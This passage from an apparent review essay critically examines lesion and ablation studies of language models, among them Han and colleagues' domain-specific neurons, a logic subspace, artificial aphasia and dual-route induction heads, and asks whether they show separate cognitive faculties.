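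Drori's results don't refute the specific circuits that Gao and colleagues described, partly because Drori used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits. Mean ablation might have been more faithful, but it required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Someone replying to the post suggested letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate, as Bushnaq and colleagues do in parameter decomposition, so that a circuit can't rely on one convenient combination. Drori proposes choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than ordinary ones.

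## Do lesions show that language models have separate faculties?

Since 2025, several research groups have looked for dissociations in language models. Their experiments can support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is selective vulnerability, where a lesion impairs one task more than another, perhaps only because that task is more fragile. The second is specialisation in degree, where some components matter more for one group of tasks and others for another. Showing this requires at least two lesions with opposite effects. The strongest claim is that the model has separate mechanisms, so it performs the tasks by different computations and either could work without the other.

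### Neurons for four kinds of task

Brain scans suggest that people use different networks of brain regions for language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and reasoning about physical objects. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same division in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It used 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers. In one pair, a hollow rubber duck floats and an iron chain sinks.

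For each task, they used attribution patching to estimate the importance of every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer, and kept the top 0.1% (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). Two tasks from the same domain shared roughly 23% of their top neurons (12.9% of the two sets combined), while two tasks from different domains shared roughly 6% (3.0% of the two sets combined). Two random sets would share about 0.1%. So the domains aren't cleanly separate, and even tasks in the same domain mostly have different top neurons.

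To measure causal effects, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on another, patching in those neurons' activity from the other prompt of each pair. With 46 tasks, there are 2,070 combinations of a source task and a different target task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't. By domain, the falls in percentage points were:

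| Domain | Own neurons, own tasks | Own neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The contrast was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning. It also weakened as the lesions grew. In Qwen2.5-32B, patching the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1% lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them.

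### Checking one double dissociation

Han and colleagues present language and physical reasoning as a double dissociation. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car differs from one kept at room temperature. With its top language neurons set to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. With its top physical-reasoning neurons set to zero, it wrote grammatically but reached wrong conclusions.

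That is only one question, so averages over many prompts are better evidence. Han and colleagues repeated the main experiment in this model with three kinds of replacement activity. The table gives the falls in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Replacement | Language neurons, language tasks | Language neurons, other domains | Physical neurons, physical tasks | Physical neurons, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
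| Activity on the other prompt | 19.6 | 0.4 | 14.9 | 3.6 |
| Average activity | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Zero | 8.5 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 0.6 |

With activity from the other prompt, the results cross over, as Shallice's test requires. Lesioning the language neurons lowered performance on tasks in other domains by 0.4 points on average. About nine of those 38 tasks are physical, so even if the whole drop had fallen on them, they would have lost only about 1.7 points on average, compared with 14.9 when the physical neurons were lesioned. Lesioning neurons from other domains also lowered performance on the language tasks by 0.4 points on average, so the same limit applies in the other direction. These limits assume that no lesion improved performance, and they apply to averages over a domain. Han and colleagues don't give the effects for individual pairs of tasks, so we can't tell whether, say, subject–verb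 agreement and buoyancy cross over too.

The two lesions are reasonably well matched in severity, since they cover the same number of neurons and do similar damage in their own domains. The tasks are also reasonably well matched in difficulty. Before any damage, the six models answered both prompts of a pair correctly about 84% of the time on language tasks and 81% on physical ones. Each lesion also does more damage in its own domain than in the other, which counts against the possibility that the remaining differences produced the result by making one domain more sensitive to any damage.

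The choice of replacement is a bigger problem. Five of the eight language tasks depend on whether a word is singular or plural, so many of the language neurons probably respond to that difference. The two prompts in a buoyancy pair may not differ in this way, in which case the language neurons would have nearly the same activity on both. Swapping that activity would then do little, even if the model needed these neurons to read the question. In Khemais's terms, the swap would measure the neurons' contrast but not their level.

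Replacing the activity with an average or with zero avoids this problem, but the effects are then much smaller. Replacing the physical neurons' activity with averages lowered scores on the physical tasks by only 1.8 points. By the calculation above, doing the same to the language neurons could have lowered those scores by up to 2.5 points, so the published figures no longer guarantee a crossover. There would be no crossover only if most of the damage outside language fell on the physical tasks, which seems unlikely.

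Han and colleagues report no lesions of randomly chosen neurons. Lesioning neurons from other domains is a partial substitute, since those sets are equally large and come from the same selection procedure. But a size-matched comparison also requires the lesions to disturb the model's activity equally, and the published results don't show whether they do. If the language neurons barely change between two buoyancy prompts, swapping their activity is a much smaller disturbance than swapping that of the physical neurons.

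Similar wording could also explain part of the result. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples followed by a new case. Han and colleagues controlled for prompt similarity and still found that tasks in the same domain shared more neurons. However, they applied this control to the neuron overlap and not to the effects of lesions, and it didn't account for similarity between the answers.

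They also ran the attribution on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks, and found that only language was separate from the other domains. This suggests that the prompts alone don't produce the four domains. It is weaker evidence about whether the answers do, because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts of a reasoning pair. Neurons that promote particular answers would have been hard to detect in GPT-2, even if they explain much of the overlap in larger models.

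If lesioning neurons selected on buoyancy damaged the two physical tasks that don't use the template as much as the templated tasks other than buoyancy, the template would be a poor explanation. The averages by domain don't show whether it did.

The evidence for specialisation in degree is good, but it doesn't show that these models have a separate faculty of language. The physical tasks are all written in English, so a model that had lost the ability to process language couldn't answer them. More likely, many of the language neurons help choose the right form of a word.

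### Shared components and shared abilities

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found a less clear division. They compared formal tasks, which require correct grammar, word forms and word categories, with functional tasks, which require reasoning, knowledge or keeping track of a situation. For each of ten main tasks, they searched five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

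The formal circuits shared few connections, though they should have shared many if the models had one language system. The median overlap between two formal circuits was 15%, compared with 11% between a formal and a functional circuit. Much of the overlap came from connections between MLPs that appeared in every circuit.

The formal and functional tasks separated more clearly when Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks. They scored a circuit 0 if it did no better than the fully corrupted model and 1 if it matched the intact one. The median score was 0.11 when a circuit from one formal task was run on another, 0.14 when both tasks were functional, and between 0.01 and 0.05 when the tasks came from different groups. An automatic clustering of these scores put the formal tasks together. The separation was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or neurons.

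These two results are compatible. Overlap can understate how much two circuits have in common, because different connections can do the same job, as in the circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted. Even so, a median score of 0.11 is low. If the circuits for two formal tasks both contained a complete language system, each should be able to perform the other's task, but usually it can't.

Han and colleagues found a much sharper contrast between language and other domains, perhaps partly because they counted only the top 0.1% of neurons. When they included the top 5%, tasks in the same domain overlapped only 1.4 times as much as tasks in different domains. Hanna and colleagues' figures of 15% and 11% give a similar ratio, although they counted connections rather than neurons.

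Hanna and colleagues also criticise an earlier claim that language models contain a "language network". The claim was based on an experiment that set to zero the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. This selection method tends to pick neurons with unusually large activity, up to 20 times that of others in the same layer. Silencing such neurons may damage almost any ability, so a loss of language after the lesion is not evidence that they are specialised for language.

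### Keeping and removing a logic subspace

In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) looked for a dissociation in a few directions of the residual stream. They asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B to answer 1 if a short argument was valid and 2 if it was invalid. For example, "If the desk is cool, then it is pink" and "The desk is pink" don't imply that the desk is cool.

At a chosen layer, they searched for the smallest set of directions that preserved the model's answers when they removed everything else. The operation is

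h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ),

where h is the activity, μ is its average over unrelated text, and the columns of U are the directions to keep. Replacing UUᵀ with I − UUᵀ does the opposite, removing those directions and keeping the rest.

A two-dimensional subspace of Qwen's 4,096 dimensions at layer 22 was enough for judging arguments, as was a one-dimensional subspace of Gemma's 3,840 at layer 21. With only this subspace left, the models judged 96–99% of new arguments correctly, including arguments made of nonsense words, but did no better than chance on tests of factual knowledge, memory for words, arithmetic and the ability to ignore a distracting word. When only the subspace was removed, accuracy on the arguments fell to 50–51%, where guessing gives 50%, and the other tests were largely unaffected.

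The experiment that keeps only the subspace is weaker evidence of selectivity than it looks, because a model left with one or two dimensions at a layer would probably fail most unrelated tasks, whichever dimensions they were. A full model would probably still perform well after losing one or two random dimensions. Kean and Boix-Adsera report no comparison with random subspaces, but removing a random one is unlikely to reduce performance on logic to chance. The drop to chance when the subspace is removed is therefore good evidence that the model depends on these directions for its answers.

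The subspace may, however, hold the verdict rather than the process that reached it. One number is enough to distinguish "valid" from "invalid", and the selected layers are close to where a simple readout could first recover the validity of an argument. Removing a finished verdict would reduce accuracy to chance even if the model had reached it with the same components it uses for arithmetic. But the subspace may hold more than the verdict, because activity in a two-dimensional version of Gemma's subspace clustered by form of argument. Searching for an equally small subspace for each of the other tasks would help show whether logic is special, which it isn't if every task with two possible answers has one.

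Kean and Boix-Adsera tested whether the answer format mattered. In the last layer they studied in Qwen, removing the logic subspace reduced accuracy on factual questions to 0% when the answers were labelled 1 and 2, but had no effect when they were labelled A and B. So in that layer the subspace mainly controlled the choice of label. In the middle layers, removing it preserved accuracy on the factual questions with either set of labels, so the shared labels can't explain the main result.

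The results for longer chains of deduction also count against a general faculty of logic. Removing the subspace impaired performance on these chains, and so did keeping only the subspace. The subspace therefore contributes to this kind of reasoning but isn't sufficient for it.

### Do damaged models resemble people with aphasia?

Aphasia is a loss of language abilities caused by brain damage. If language could break down in only a few ways, damaged language models might show the same patterns of symptoms as patients. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, tested this in five models with about a billion parameters each. They set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix to zero and collected 112,426 responses from the damaged models. A separate language model then checked the responses, along with 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection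 of speech from people with and without aphasia, for the same symptoms:

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic speech | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller sample that clinicians had checked, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, compared with three in the models' texts. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, but none of the 255 from models did. The models always chose the most probable next token, which can lead to repetition loops, so this way of choosing tokens probably exaggerates some of the differences.

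Damage to attention and damage to MLPs produced symptoms at similar rates but in slightly different proportions. MLP lesions led to more vague and off-topic responses, while attention lesions did relatively more harm to fluency and word sounds. The difference appeared in all three model families and remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms. This is evidence of partial specialisation, although they acknowledge that they couldn't perfectly match the lesions by their overall effect on the model.

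Researchers can still find lesions that imitate a particular syndrome if they search for them. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal made a model's story or instructions sound like those of a patient with aphasia. The search targeted Broca's aphasia (halting, ungrammatical speech), Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech that makes little sense), and aphasia in general. A trained classifier judged the results, and the search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models.

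However, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts, though they still caused general damage. The two kinds of lesion also shared many heads, typically 54% of those in the smaller lesion. These results show selective vulnerability in the one answer that guided the search, but not that the removed heads specialise in grammar or meaning. The search resembles Juola and Plunkett's selection of extreme cases from many random lesions, except that it used an algorithm to find extremes instead of sampling at random.

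Adding a direction to the activity of an intact model worked better. The researchers calculated each direction from the difference between the model's activity on patients' speech and on healthy speech. The classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts. The models evidently represent some of the differences between the two kinds of speech, but that isn't evidence that they have a part whose loss would cause either syndrome.

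### When two kinds of damage can't be compared

Researchers need to measure two abilities on a common scale before they can say that a lesion damages one more than the other. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tried to do this for reading and writing, which brain damage can impair separately. The reading score was how strongly the model preferred the correct word to one competitor, and the writing score was how close the correct word came to being the model's most probable next output. Saldaña Ulloa measured a lesion's severity by how much it changed the model's predictions overall, which favours neither ability, but still had to withdraw both measures of the lesions' effects.

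One measure of selectivity was the difference between the damage to reading and the damage to writing. In GPT-2, the largest damage to writing was more than 100 times the median, and the usual ways of rescaling the scores didn't correct for this, so the lesions that seemed most selective were the ones that did the most damage. Ranking the lesions on each score fixed this. But a difference between ranks can't exceed 1, and chance alone produced differences of up to 0.96 among several hundred lesions, so no lesion could stand out.

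The other measure was whether damage to reading and damage to writing rose and fell together among lesions of similar severity. In three models they did, with rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.48. But the two scores had a term in common:

reading = a − b, and writing = a − c,

where a, b and c are the log-probabilities of the correct word, the competitor and the most probable word. Suppose they are −2, −5 and −1, so that reading scores 3 and writing scores −1. If a lesion lowers only a, to −3, both scores fall by 1. Changes in a alone explained 57% of the variation in damage to reading and 96% of the variation in damage to writing. When Saldaña Ulloa removed the common term, the correlation fell to 0.13.

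One half of the double dissociation was also impossible by definition for single-token words. If a model writes the correct word, it must have ranked that word above every other, including the competitor, so it can't fail the reading test. The results don't show that reading and writing depend on the same mechanism, because these scores couldn't have revealed separate ones.

Han and colleagues avoid the common term because their language and physical scores come from different prompts, but the problem of scale still applies. A 20-point fall in grammar and a 16-point fall in physics needn't represent similar amounts of damage, so the crossover is stronger evidence than the size of either fall.

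### Copying words and copying meanings

The strongest candidate for separate mechanisms is in copying text, a narrower ability than language or logic. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) proposes that language models copy text in two ways, with token induction heads copying the exact tokens and concept induction heads copying the meaning. The researchers identified concept heads by scoring how well each head copied concepts, so they could then use ablation to further test the heads' role.

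Ablating the concept heads impaired the models' ability to translate and to give synonyms and antonyms, but had little effect on exact copying. Ablating the token heads left the models unable to copy nonsense, which has no meaning for the concept heads to use, but they could still do the other tasks.

The errors are more informative than the opposite deficits alone. Without their token heads, the models often paraphrased sentences they had to repeat, and when they had to repeat code, they wrote code with the same meaning in a different form. We would expect such errors if a route that carries meaning had survived, but not from a general loss of ability. The separation was weaker for single-token words, so the two routes may not be completely independent.
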